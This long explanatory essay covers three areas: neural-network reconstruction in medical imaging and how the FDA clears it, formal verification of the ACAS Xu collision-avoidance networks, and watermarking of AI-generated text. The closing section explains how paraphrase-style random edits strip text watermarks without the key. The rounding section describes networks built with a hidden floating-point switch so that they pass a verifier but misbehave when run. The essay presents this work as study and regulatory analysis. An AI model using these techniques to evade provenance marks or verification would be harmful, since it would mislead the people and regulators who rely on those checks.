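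Suppose the two weights agree in every digit the algorithm has read so far. It can't keep reading until they differ, because they may be equal and it would never stop. Whenever it stops to answer, the next digit could make either solution the right one. The solutions are 1.41 apart, so any answer is wrong by at least 0.7 in one of the cases. An algorithm that picks a solution by tossing a coin is right half the time. If the measurement is 0.001 instead of 1, the unavoidable error falls to about 0.0007, so three digits of accuracy are possible but four are not.

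Colbrook and colleagues observed the same barrier in an experiment with two types of network. For a class built with $K$ = 6, the errors were 0.0000030 and 0.0000015, small enough for five digits of accuracy but not six. Making the input data about a million times more precise didn't help. For a class with $K$ = 1, the errors stayed at about 0.30 and 0.26.

An error of 0.3 could matter to a radiologist, though an error in the sixth decimal place would not. But Colbrook and colleagues constructed these classes to defeat algorithms, and they did not show that hospital scans belong to one. A "correct" answer is also only a solution to the optimisation problem, which may differ from the patient's anatomy. The theorem refutes the argument that if a good network exists, training can find it. The simpler argument about two patients with similar measurements better explains the failures of actual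 scans.

### Networks with a guarantee

The same paper contains a positive theorem, under two extra conditions. The images must be approximately sparse in wavelets, which means that a small number of simple patterns at different scales describes them well. The scanner must also take its measurements in a pattern that can tell such images apart. Then there is a constant $C$ such that any two sparse images satisfy

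$$\|x-x'\| \le C\,\|A(x-x')\|.$$

If $C$ is 10, two sparse images whose measurements differ by 0.1 can differ by at most 1. This rules out the earlier example's pairing of a healthy patient with one who has a tumour of length 10. Colbrook and colleagues prove that measurements chosen at random in a suitable way very probably meet the condition, if there are enough of them for the number of patterns in the image.

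Under these conditions, an algorithm can build a stable and accurate network, which Colbrook and colleagues call a FIRENET. Its error is at most proportional to $\delta + e^{-n}$, where $n$ grows with the number of layers and $\delta$ covers the noise and the image's departure from sparsity. The layers carry out the steps of a classical optimisation method, so the guarantee comes from explicit assumptions about images. A search for harmful perturbations found none that made the FIRENET unstable, even though it was more thorough than the search that had found them for AUTOMAP. Adding FIRENET layers to the end of AUTOMAP stabilised that network too.

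Another experiment compared a FIRENET with two ordinary networks trained on images of ellipses. The ordinary network trained without noise could reproduce a small line of text but was unstable, while the one trained with noise was stable but almost erased the text. The FIRENET was stable and kept the text.

The guarantee still doesn't protect every lesion, because it limits the total error over the whole image. Suppose a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels differs from its surroundings by 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That difference has length 1. An image of 320 by 320 pixels with a typical brightness of 0.3 has length 96, so a guaranteed error of at most 2% allows an error of length 1.92, which is enough to delete the lesion. A regulator who accepted such a guarantee would need to ask how large an error it allows in the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis.

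### Are classical methods safer?

Antun and colleagues used classical methods as a benchmark and found that the harmful perturbations did not affect them. They had searched for those perturbations using the networks, and then gave the same altered images to the classical methods. The result therefore shows that the reconstruction was possible, but it doesn't rule out other perturbations that would harm the classical methods.

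Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, compared trained networks, a network that needs no training images, and classical sparse methods on MRI data. All of them were vulnerable to small perturbations chosen separately for each method. When the researchers moved from one kind of scan to another, the classical methods lost about as much quality as the networks, because the classical methods' settings were tuned for the first kind. The methods with the best overall image quality also recovered small details best.

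Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached a more favourable conclusion about networks. They tested several standard designs on simulated MRI and CT problems and on real fastMRI data. They compared the networks with total-variation minimisation, a classical method that prefers images with few edges and has a mathematical stability guarantee. They searched for the worst perturbation for each method, and the networks were robust in this comparison. They had added noise to the training data, which may partly explain why their results differ from those of Antun and colleagues. The experiment with the erased text suggests that such training can make at least some networks lose detail.

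In the later version of their paper, Gottschling and colleagues accept that some studies have found classical methods vulnerable too, though others have found them robust. They suggest that the results depend on how researchers implement the classical methods, and that at high acceleration the problem itself becomes sensitive to noise. They also replaced the January 2020 subtitle, "why deep learning for inverse problems is typically unstable", with one that mentions hallucinations and a trade-off between accuracy and stability. Most of the theorems now cover any method. A rule that treated neural networks as unstable and older software as safe would therefore have little support.

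There is still a good reason to treat them differently. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) added a simulated lesion to a brain scan and reconstructed the scan with a conventional method and with a network. Both methods preserved the lesion at 4-fold acceleration and lost it at 8-fold. The conventional 8-fold image was so poor that a radiologist would have distrusted it, but the network's image seemed good enough for a diagnosis.

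### How the FDA clears reconstruction software

Delfino and her co-authors work at the FDA but were writing in their own names. They explain that most imaging devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Many devices have a very general stated purpose, such as producing diagnostic images of the whole body. For these, the FDA usually accepts laboratory measurements, sample images and overall ratings of image quality, and generally doesn't require evidence that doctors can still find a particular disease.

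General Electric made the first deep-learning software for CT reconstruction that the FDA cleared, according to *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. Innolitics (2019), a consultancy that summarises FDA filings, reports that nine radiologists rated images from 60 past cases on a five-point scale. Even if none of the 60 had contained a hallucination, the $3/n$ rule from the weld example would show only that fewer than about 5% of similar cases do.

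More recent filings include numerical limits, but on other quantities. For General Electric's Sonic DL, which the FDA cleared in June 2025, Innolitics lists a study of 120 cases from 54 people and an average error below 5% in the measured volumes of brain tissue. A tumour 1 cm across takes up about 0.04% of a brain, so it could vanish from the image without affecting that figure. For SubtleHD, software that removes noise from MRI images, Innolitics reports that the signal-to-noise ratio had to rise by at least 40% in uniform regions for at least 90% of the data. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, averaging each pixel with one neighbour raises the ratio by 41%. SubtleHD also had to pass a sharpness test, which should catch such blurring, but neither test would reveal a missing lesion elsewhere in the image.

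A CT study by Jensen and colleagues, which Delfino and colleagues describe, shows that image quality can be misleading. Three radiologists looked for liver metastases (cancer that has spread to the liver) in standard scans and in low-dose scans reconstructed with AI. They gave the AI images a higher average score, 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4, and the signal-to-noise ratio was also better. But they found only 136 of 161 metastases in the AI images, compared with 159 in the standard ones. The lower dose may explain some of the difference. Still, a study of one task with 161 lesions was enough to reveal a serious drop in detection that did not show up in the usual quality measures.

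### What the mathematics changed at the FDA

Antun and colleagues named the FDA as an intended user of their stability test, and some of the agency's scientists have studied the subject. An abstract listed under Delfino's name by SPIE, the optics society, raises the concern that networks may be unstable in ways that are hard to see in patient images. The researchers trained AUTOMAP on 50,000 pairs of image patches from healthy brains, then tested it on artificial test images called phantoms and brain images with an added lesion-like object. The network reduced noise in ordinary brain images but did worse on the phantoms and around the lesion-like object. Because phantoms are designed, the correct image is known exactly, which is seldom true for a patient.

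Delfino and colleagues also cite Antun's experiments and the first version of *The troublesome kernel*. They write that the instabilities are "intrinsic to the data-driven nature of neural networks" and that neither a different design nor more training data can eliminate them. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. They don't mention FIRENETs or the two studies that compared networks with classical methods, and according to the theorems, the problem comes from missing measurements, which limit any method. Their warning that AI cannot by itself add information about the individual patient is better supported.

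The effect on official guidance is harder to find. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers* describes it as covering risks over a product's whole life. The draft treats inputs altered to deceive a model as a cybersecurity threat, much as the EU's AI Act does, but it sets no limit on how strongly a reconstruction may react to noise. MedTech Dive reported that in April 2026 the head of the FDA's device centre, Michelle Tarver, still planned to issue a final version. The FDA had placed it on the second-priority list of its guidance agenda.

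The FDA finished guidance in August 2025 on plans for changing AI devices after approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the guidance's recommendations as nonbinding. Under such a plan, a manufacturer can make changes the FDA agreed to in advance without a new application each time. A plan that checks only average image quality could let through an update that leaves more lesions out of the images.

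Hospitals can also combine networks. *AI-Powered MRI Software Gets Expanded FDA Clearance* (Hall, April 2026) reported that the FDA had cleared AIRS Medical's SwiftMR for use with scanner manufacturers' own deep-learning reconstruction. If each of two networks can magnify a small change 5 times, the pair can magnify it up to 25 times, so testing each network separately doesn't establish how stable the pair is.

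Iagaru and colleagues offer a calculation that a regulator could ask for before anyone builds a network. It searches a large collection of realistic images for pairs that could have produced the same measurements, allowing for noise. The greatest difference within any such pair limits the size of the details that can be wrongly transferred, as long as a method's outputs are realistic and fit the measurements. If some pairs differ by a whole tumour, the scan is too fast for finding tumours of that size, whatever the software. The result depends on which images are in the collection, since a rare tumour that appears in none of them can't affect the calculation.

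The FDA could also require manufacturers to insert lesions of a stated size into test scans and report the highest acceleration at which radiologists still find them. Delfino and colleagues object that nobody could test every use of a general-purpose scanner. That is a reason to test a few important uses, such as finding liver metastases, and to name them on the label. Manufacturers can already submit such evidence to claim a more specific purpose for a device, but the FDA doesn't usually require it for a general one.

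## Aircraft collision avoidance: verifying a neural network

Collision avoidance for drones is easier to specify than brain scan reconstruction. Nobody can write down exactly which scans contain a tumour, so any proof about reconstruction software depends on assumptions about images. Collision avoidance software takes in seven quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and returns one of five instructions. Engineers can state precisely which instructions would be wrong in which situations, and researchers have proved that certain neural networks never give those instructions in those situations.

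### Forty-five networks instead of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out in advance the best instruction for a very large number of situations and stored the results in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up over 2 GB of memory, which is a concern on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to replace it, and these take up less than 3 MB.

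The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous instruction and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (rounded to one of nine values). Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total and scores five instructions: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score.

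Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the $3/n$ rule, that many encounters without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 500,000, but only for encounters like the simulated ones. For large airliners, authorities want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. A network also gives answers for situations between the simulated ones, and testing can't rule out a small region where those answers are wrong.

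### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have and checked them with a program called Reluplex. Some of the results were:

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 |
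| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never answers "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network answers "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | no answer in time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last instruction was "weak left", the network answers "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false |

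The second property failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues explain that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous instruction, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is already far away. The researchers later judged this acceptable, and they may well be right, since an aircraft that keeps changing course is hard to predict. But if a developer can drop a property after its network fails, a regulator learns less from the properties that remain. The regulator should therefore agree the list of properties before anyone runs the verifier, and ask for a written reason for every later change.

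Together, the ten properties also don't guarantee that the aircraft never collide. Each one concerns a single answer from the network, while a collision depends on a sequence of instructions and on how both aircraft move between them. Proving that collisions can't happen therefore requires a mathematical model of the flight as well as the network, and the proof applies to real flights only to the extent that the model is accurate.

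### Splitting a network into linear cases

A ReLU neuron is "off" when its weighted sum is negative, so that it outputs zero, and "on" otherwise. Fixing the state of every neuron makes the whole network a linear function. Computers can use linear programming to quickly check whether a linear function exceeds a limit on a region with flat sides.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one input $x$ and two neurons. Its output is

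$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

Suppose the specification is that $y$ is at most 1 for every $x$ between −1 and 1. The quickest approach is to bound each neuron separately. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the specification, because the two neurons can't both output 1 for the same $x$.

The verifier therefore splits the problem on the first neuron. If that neuron is on, $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs zero, and $y = x$ is at most 1. If it is off, $x$ lies between −1 and 0, and $y = -x$ is at most 1. Both cases satisfy the specification, so the proof is complete. Two neurons have four combinations of on and off, but the verifier needs to check only two because the first neuron's state determines the second's.

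The same procedure can refute a false claim. Katz and colleagues write that this network's output is always identical to its input. That is true in the first case, but in the second $y = -x$, so an input of −1 gives an output of 1. The network computes the absolute value of $x$. The error does not affect their example, which uses only inputs from 0 to 1. But it shows that five experts can misjudge a network with two neurons, so it seems sensible to have a machine check one with 300.

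With 300 neurons there are $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, or about $10^{90}$, far too many to try. Reluplex avoids most of them. It first looks for a solution while ignoring the on/off rule, then repairs the neurons that violate the rule. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Splitting about 10% of the neurons often settled the rest. Proving the first property in the table took an average of about 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours per network, across the 41 networks for which Reluplex succeeded. On eight simpler questions, with a limit of four hours each, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

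### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that verification, phrased as the question "Is there an input that violates the specification?", is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" is easy to check, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Someone who has found a violation can supply the on/off state of every neuron, and linear programming then quickly confirms that a violating input exists.

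The proof of the second part shows how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network, so that a verifier for networks could also solve formulas. To test verifiers in VNN-COMP, an annual competition, Edoardo Manino built a version that needs only one hidden layer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the structure of this version.

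Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", all of which must be true. This clause becomes the neuron

$$\max(0,\; b - a - c).$$

The clause fails only if $a$ is false, $b$ is true and $c$ is false. The neuron outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons' outputs, so it reaches 1 only if no clause fails.

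But a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false, and setting every variable to 0.5 would switch off every clause neuron. Each variable $x$ therefore gets two more neurons, which one can combine as

$$\max(0, x) - 2\max(0,\; x - \tfrac12).$$

Between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends. The second output sums these values over all the variables. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second output at most 0. A formula with $v$ variables and $c$ clauses becomes a network with $c + 2v$ neurons, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

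This proof shows that some networks are as hard to verify as the hardest formulas are to solve, but it doesn't show that the ACAS Xu networks are among them. Those networks encode a table of sensible manoeuvres, not a logical formula. There are also only 45 of them, whereas NP-completeness concerns how running time grows over an infinite family of problems, so it implies nothing about how long any particular network takes to verify. A developer who asks for an exemption because "verification is NP-complete" should have to show that current tools fail on its own product.

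### How far the tools have come

In VNN-COMP, the organisers run every tool on the same networks, using rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and thirteen took part in July 2026. The test still includes the ACAS Xu properties, with the first four now checked on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 questions. Three tools solved all of them within the 116-second limit for each, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. All three found that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47, so a solve rate of 100% does not mean that the networks passed every check.

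Over the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. Like the other leading tools, it computes bounds and splits when they are too loose, as in the two-neuron example, but its bounds also account for how the neurons depend on each other. It runs on graphics processors. The table gives the best result for some of the test sets.

| Networks | Number of weights | Inputs | Questions | Answered by the best tool |
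|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (Collins Aerospace) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| Generators of road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The image generators have up to 68 million weights but only five inputs, and the tools did better on them than on much smaller networks with thousands of inputs. So a regulator can't judge from a network's size alone whether it can be verified.

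These percentages partly reflect how hard each set is. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the CIFAR-100 set and left out images that a basic method could verify, so the score is lower than it would be on ordinary images. Other sets have very weak specifications, such as one that requires a robot's classifier to keep its answer when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

The hardest set came from classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen had trained so that verifiers could prove them robust. The best tool answered 63% of the 60 questions, many of which Kaulen had picked because they were difficult. On the full collection of 60,000 questions, α,β-CROWN exceeded the 1,000-second limit on only 5%. The networks are a bigger problem than the time limit. When an attacker may change each colour value by 2 of 255 steps, one network labels 84% of small photographs correctly, but the tool could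 prove the label stable for only 66%. With 8 steps, accuracy is 57% and the provable share is 35%. A wider version of the first network was 2 percentage points more accurate, but its provable share was 6 points lower. Its timeout rate was 8 points higher, so a faster verifier might recover those proofs.

Verification of transformers, the design behind chatbots, is at an earlier stage. The competition's two image transformers have about 70,000 weights and two or three layers, because larger ones were too difficult to verify. They label only about 60% of their images correctly. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and likewise found that scaling to large models and real-world validation remain weak points.

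An authority without specialists would also get less out of the tools. One entry, SuperSimple, combines only a standard attack with a standard bound to show what a non-expert could achieve, and it answered 46% of the questions. The gap between non-experts and specialists may be closing. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 92%, and its two developers had Anthropic's Claude write the program over two months.

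### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Verification is NP-complete, so if P is not equal to NP, the time that a general verifier needs must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of neurons. It could still grow fairly slowly, for example as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, which is only about 164,000 for 300 neurons. If the exponential-time hypothesis is true, such slow growth is impossible for 3-SAT, and therefore for verification too, because the construction turns a formula into a network with not many more neurons than the formula has variables and clauses.

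The October 2026 refutation removed the support for this bound, although such a bound may still be true, as Fortnow noted on Computational Complexity. The claim that no verifier can be fast on all networks now depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question.

The new 3-SAT algorithm is also barely faster than an exponential one. According to Aaronson (2026), its running time for $n$ variables grows roughly like

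$$e^{\,n/\sqrt{\log n}}.$$

Ignoring constants, the exponent is 3.7 times smaller than $n$ for a formula with a million variables. For it to be 10 times smaller than $n$, the formula would need about $10^{43}$ variables.

A faster method for formulas also doesn't automatically give a faster method for networks, because the construction converts formulas into networks, not the reverse. To use the algorithm on an ACAS Xu network, an engineer would have to write out all of the network's arithmetic as a logical formula. The network has 13,000 weights, so the formula would need well over 100,000 variables, and the new algorithm would take far more steps than trying all $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off.

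Better bounds and faster hardware have mattered far more to aviation than the refutation. If a 2017 rule had exempted any property the tools couldn't settle, it would have covered five of the questions that Katz and colleagues asked about ACAS Xu, though it would cover none of them today.

### A proof about numbers that the computer doesn't use

Most verification theorems are about exact arithmetic, but aircraft computers round. The common 32-bit format can store 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts the same number. An input of 1 gives 1 in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to 16,777,216 and the neuron outputs 0. If the program does the subtraction first, the output is 1. Processors differ in the order in which they add numbers, so the same network can give different answers on two machines.

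Training is unlikely to produce a neuron like this one, but a dishonest developer could add one by hand as a hidden switch. Since 2021, researchers have built such networks that passed a verifier but misbehaved when run. They have also found adversarial examples in ordinary image classifiers for images that a verifier had certified. By 2025, they had shown that a guarantee can hold on one machine and fail on another.

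Verifiers usually round too. Reluplex did, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and restarted from the original equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them. A few tools account for their rounding errors. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor, though not necessarily on a graphics processor.

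Rounding also caused problems for the competition's referees. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the specification slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the referees run the network on it themselves with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues accept that in these borderline cases no verdict can hold for every implementation.

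A simple remedy for a small network is for the developer to calculate the largest rounding error that can occur on the aircraft's own computer, and then prove that the right instruction wins by more than that. An authority should therefore ask which processor and which software a proof covers.

A regulator should also ask who checked the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and one newcomer gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. That would suit aviation because a short checking program is much easier to trust than a large verifier.

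### What aviation authorities accept

Authorities already accept mathematical proofs for conventional aircraft software. In 2011 the industry standard for such software, DO-178C, gained a supplement on formal methods, which lets a manufacturer replace some tests with proofs. But developers following DO-178C are also expected to trace code back to requirements, and nobody can do that for an individual weight in an ACAS Xu network. The 45 networks were only an early prototype, and the 2020 industry standard for ACAS Xu uses lookup tables.

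Two organisations that write aerospace standards, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) laid out what a standard for machine learning would need. The standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's (2025) slides for an August 2025 meeting gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026, with supporting information to follow in June 2027.

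EUROCAE's description of the committee's work doesn't mention formal methods. It attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, which is misleading for a network like those in ACAS Xu. The network's weights don't change after training, and on a given computer the same input always produces the same instruction. If the standard treated every network as unpredictable, manufacturers would have little reason to go beyond statistical tests, even where a proof is feasible.

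The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published most of its thinking in a concept paper, which is guidance, not law. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and gave the public ten weeks to comment. The proposal extends the guidance to systems that act with little or no human involvement and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

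EASA also has to carry the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation law, because Article 15 doesn't apply to aircraft directly. It published its proposal for doing so, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's (2026) list of its recent work for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September included only the first.

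In that conference paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs safely within its declared operating conditions, including robustness testing. The paper doesn't mention formal methods, although EASA and Collins Aerospace had published a report on them in April 2023. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) points out that EASA states objectives but that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods meet them. A manufacturer can therefore offer a proof, but can't know in advance how much testing it will replace. EASA could reduce this uncertainty by stating that, for networks with a few physical inputs, a proof with a margin for rounding counts as evidence of robustness.

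The US Federal Aviation Administration published the first version of its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The roadmap is a plan, not a list of accepted methods, and gives formal proof no official status. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before approval from systems that keep learning in service. This distinction matters for verification because a proof covers only one fixed set of weights. If engineers retrained the ACAS Xu networks, the existing proofs would no longer apply, but they could repeat all 186 checks on one rented computer in less than six hours.

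## Marks on AI-generated content

Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content in a way that is robust, as far as this is "technically feasible". It does so even though nobody can list everything that people will do to a text after a chatbot has written it, whereas engineers could state the range of inputs that a proof about ACAS Xu had to cover. Mathematicians have proved limits on recognising machine-written text that has no mark, and on how well any mark can withstand a determined attacker. Both sides in a legal dispute have a reason to cite those proofs when they argue over what is "technically feasible".

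### A pattern in the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. A statistical watermark uses these choices to leave a pattern. In a design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key and the preceding text determine which tokens in the vocabulary are labelled "green" at each step. The model then picks green tokens somewhat more often than it otherwise would.

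Suppose half of the vocabulary is green each time. Someone who writes without the key will hit a green token about half the time, so a text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 of them. The z-score measures how far the actual number $G$ is above this expectation, in standard deviations. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}.$$

If 130 of the 200 tokens are green, $z$ is 4.2, and an unmarked text has only about a 1 in 75,000 chance of reaching that value. A 40-token text with the same share of green tokens (26) has a $z$ of only 1.9, which about 1 in 25 unmarked texts would also reach.

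Whoever runs the detector has to choose a threshold. If it flags 200-token texts when $z$ is at least 4, it will wrongly flag about 25 per million human texts. But if the model picks green tokens 65% of the time, the detector will catch only about 59% of marked texts, because the number of green tokens varies by chance. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces false alarms to fewer than one in a million, but the detector then catches only about 21% of marked texts. If the texts are 800 tokens long, it catches nearly all the marked ones at the same threshold.

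Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a different design, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. The model normally uses random numbers to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, the key and the preceding words supply those random numbers, so neither word becomes more common overall. The mark is weak where the model has little choice of words, as in factual statements, code or a person's essay that Claude only proofread.

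For images and other files, providers can also attach signed metadata, a note recording where the file came from. The signature lets anyone check who signed the note and whether it has been changed since. This is much stronger evidence than a z-score, but only while the note stays with the file. A paragraph copied from a chat window has no file to hold the note, but a watermark is part of the wording, so it is copied with the text.

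### Recognising text that has no mark

Commercial AI detectors don't have the provider's key, so they look for habits of style. How well they can work depends on how much machine text differs from human text. Total variation distance, or TV, measures this difference. It is the largest gap, for any property a text can have, between the share of machine texts with that property and the share of human texts with it. If 60% of a model's essays contain a semicolon, compared with 40% of students' essays, TV is at least 0.2. TV is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and 1 if no text could come from both.

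The share of machine-written texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human-written texts it flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text. If TV is 0.2 and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, it catches at most 21% of machine-written ones. A teacher who used it to check 1,000 honest essays and 100 machine-written ones would wrongly accuse about 10 students and catch at most about 21 of the machine-written essays.

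Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this limit to bound a standard measure of detectors, the AUROC. It is the probability that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so guessing achieves 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. A detector with false-alarm rate $f$ catches at most $f + \text{TV}$ of the machine texts, and never more than all of them. Averaging this limit over every $f$ from 0 to 1 gives

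$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac12 + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

For a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate. If half of the texts come from each source, even the best detector misclassifies a share $(1-\text{TV})/2$ of them, which is 40% for a TV of 0.2.

The theorem holds for any detector, but nobody knows the true TV for student essays, so 0.2 is only an illustration. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated TV in experiments and found that it fell as language models became more advanced.

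Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, answered that a detector may have more than one sample to work with. Suppose semicolons are the only difference and a detector gets 100 independent essays from the same source. About 60 will contain a semicolon if a machine wrote them, and about 40 if people did. A detector with a cutoff of 50 is wrong only about 2% of the time. The TV between the two kinds of collection is 0.96, and the bound on the AUROC rises to 0.999. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that enough samples always make reliable detection possible, as long as the TV for a single sample isn't exactly zero. The number needed grows as $1/\text{TV}^2$, according to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), so if a model halves the TV, detection requires four times as many samples.

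This helps a social network investigate an account with thousands of posts, but a teacher usually has only one essay. A longer essay may contain more evidence, but its sentences aren't independent samples. Suppose a model imitates students perfectly in 80% of its essays and can be told apart from them only in the other 20%. Then TV can't exceed 0.2, however long the essays are.

The bound also treats human writers as one group. A detector with a low average false-alarm rate can still wrongly flag many people whose style resembles a machine's. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Liang and colleagues that found several detectors biased against non-native English speakers.

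Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a watermark can avoid the bound because it deliberately makes machine text different from human text. For someone with the key, the total variation distance (TV) between long marked texts and human ones is close to 1. The bound is therefore a good argument for marking text, provided that the mark survives.

### Can a mark survive someone who wants it gone?

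Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly making the content worse. A weak watermark survives only certain kinds of change, such as small edits. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

1. The attacker can judge whether an altered answer is at least as good as the original.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and a manageable number of such changes can lead from any good answer to practically any other.

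The conclusion is that an efficient attacker can, with high probability, obtain an answer that is at least as good as the original and that the detector doesn't recognise. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works.

The reason is the detector's false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags at most 1% of texts must, on average, leave at least 99% of good answers unflagged. If an attacker ends up with a good answer unrelated to the original, the detector will therefore almost certainly not flag it. The new answer doesn't have to mean the same thing as the original. A student who wants to cheat, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade, and many different essays would.

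Zhang and colleagues argue that their assumption about quality is realistic because judging an answer is usually no harder than writing it, and they expect the assumption to become easier to satisfy as models improve. Their reasoning seems right for school essays, but less obviously so for a legal brief that one wrong citation would ruin.

The assumption about small changes is more doubtful. Zhang and colleagues concede that it fails if a question has only one good answer, but reply that nobody could watermark that answer either, since watermarking requires a choice between answers. Their reply doesn't cover every case. A model could leave a mark by choosing among the many good sonnets on a subject, but changing one word of a sonnet often spoils the rhyme or the metre. If every series of small changes from one good sonnet to another passes through bad ones, the theorem doesn't apply.

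Even where a route exists, it may be very long. Seven ordinary riffle shuffles mix a pack of cards well, but someone who only swaps neighbouring cards at random needs tens of thousands of swaps. The theorem requires good answers to mix reasonably fast, but nobody has proved that real texts do.

Zhang and colleagues tested their result on three watermarks for text, using Llama 2, a fairly small model from 2023. Their attacks lowered the average z-scores from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the level that one unmarked text in 20 exceeds. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the original texts only slightly, but the quality scores cover only successful attacks.

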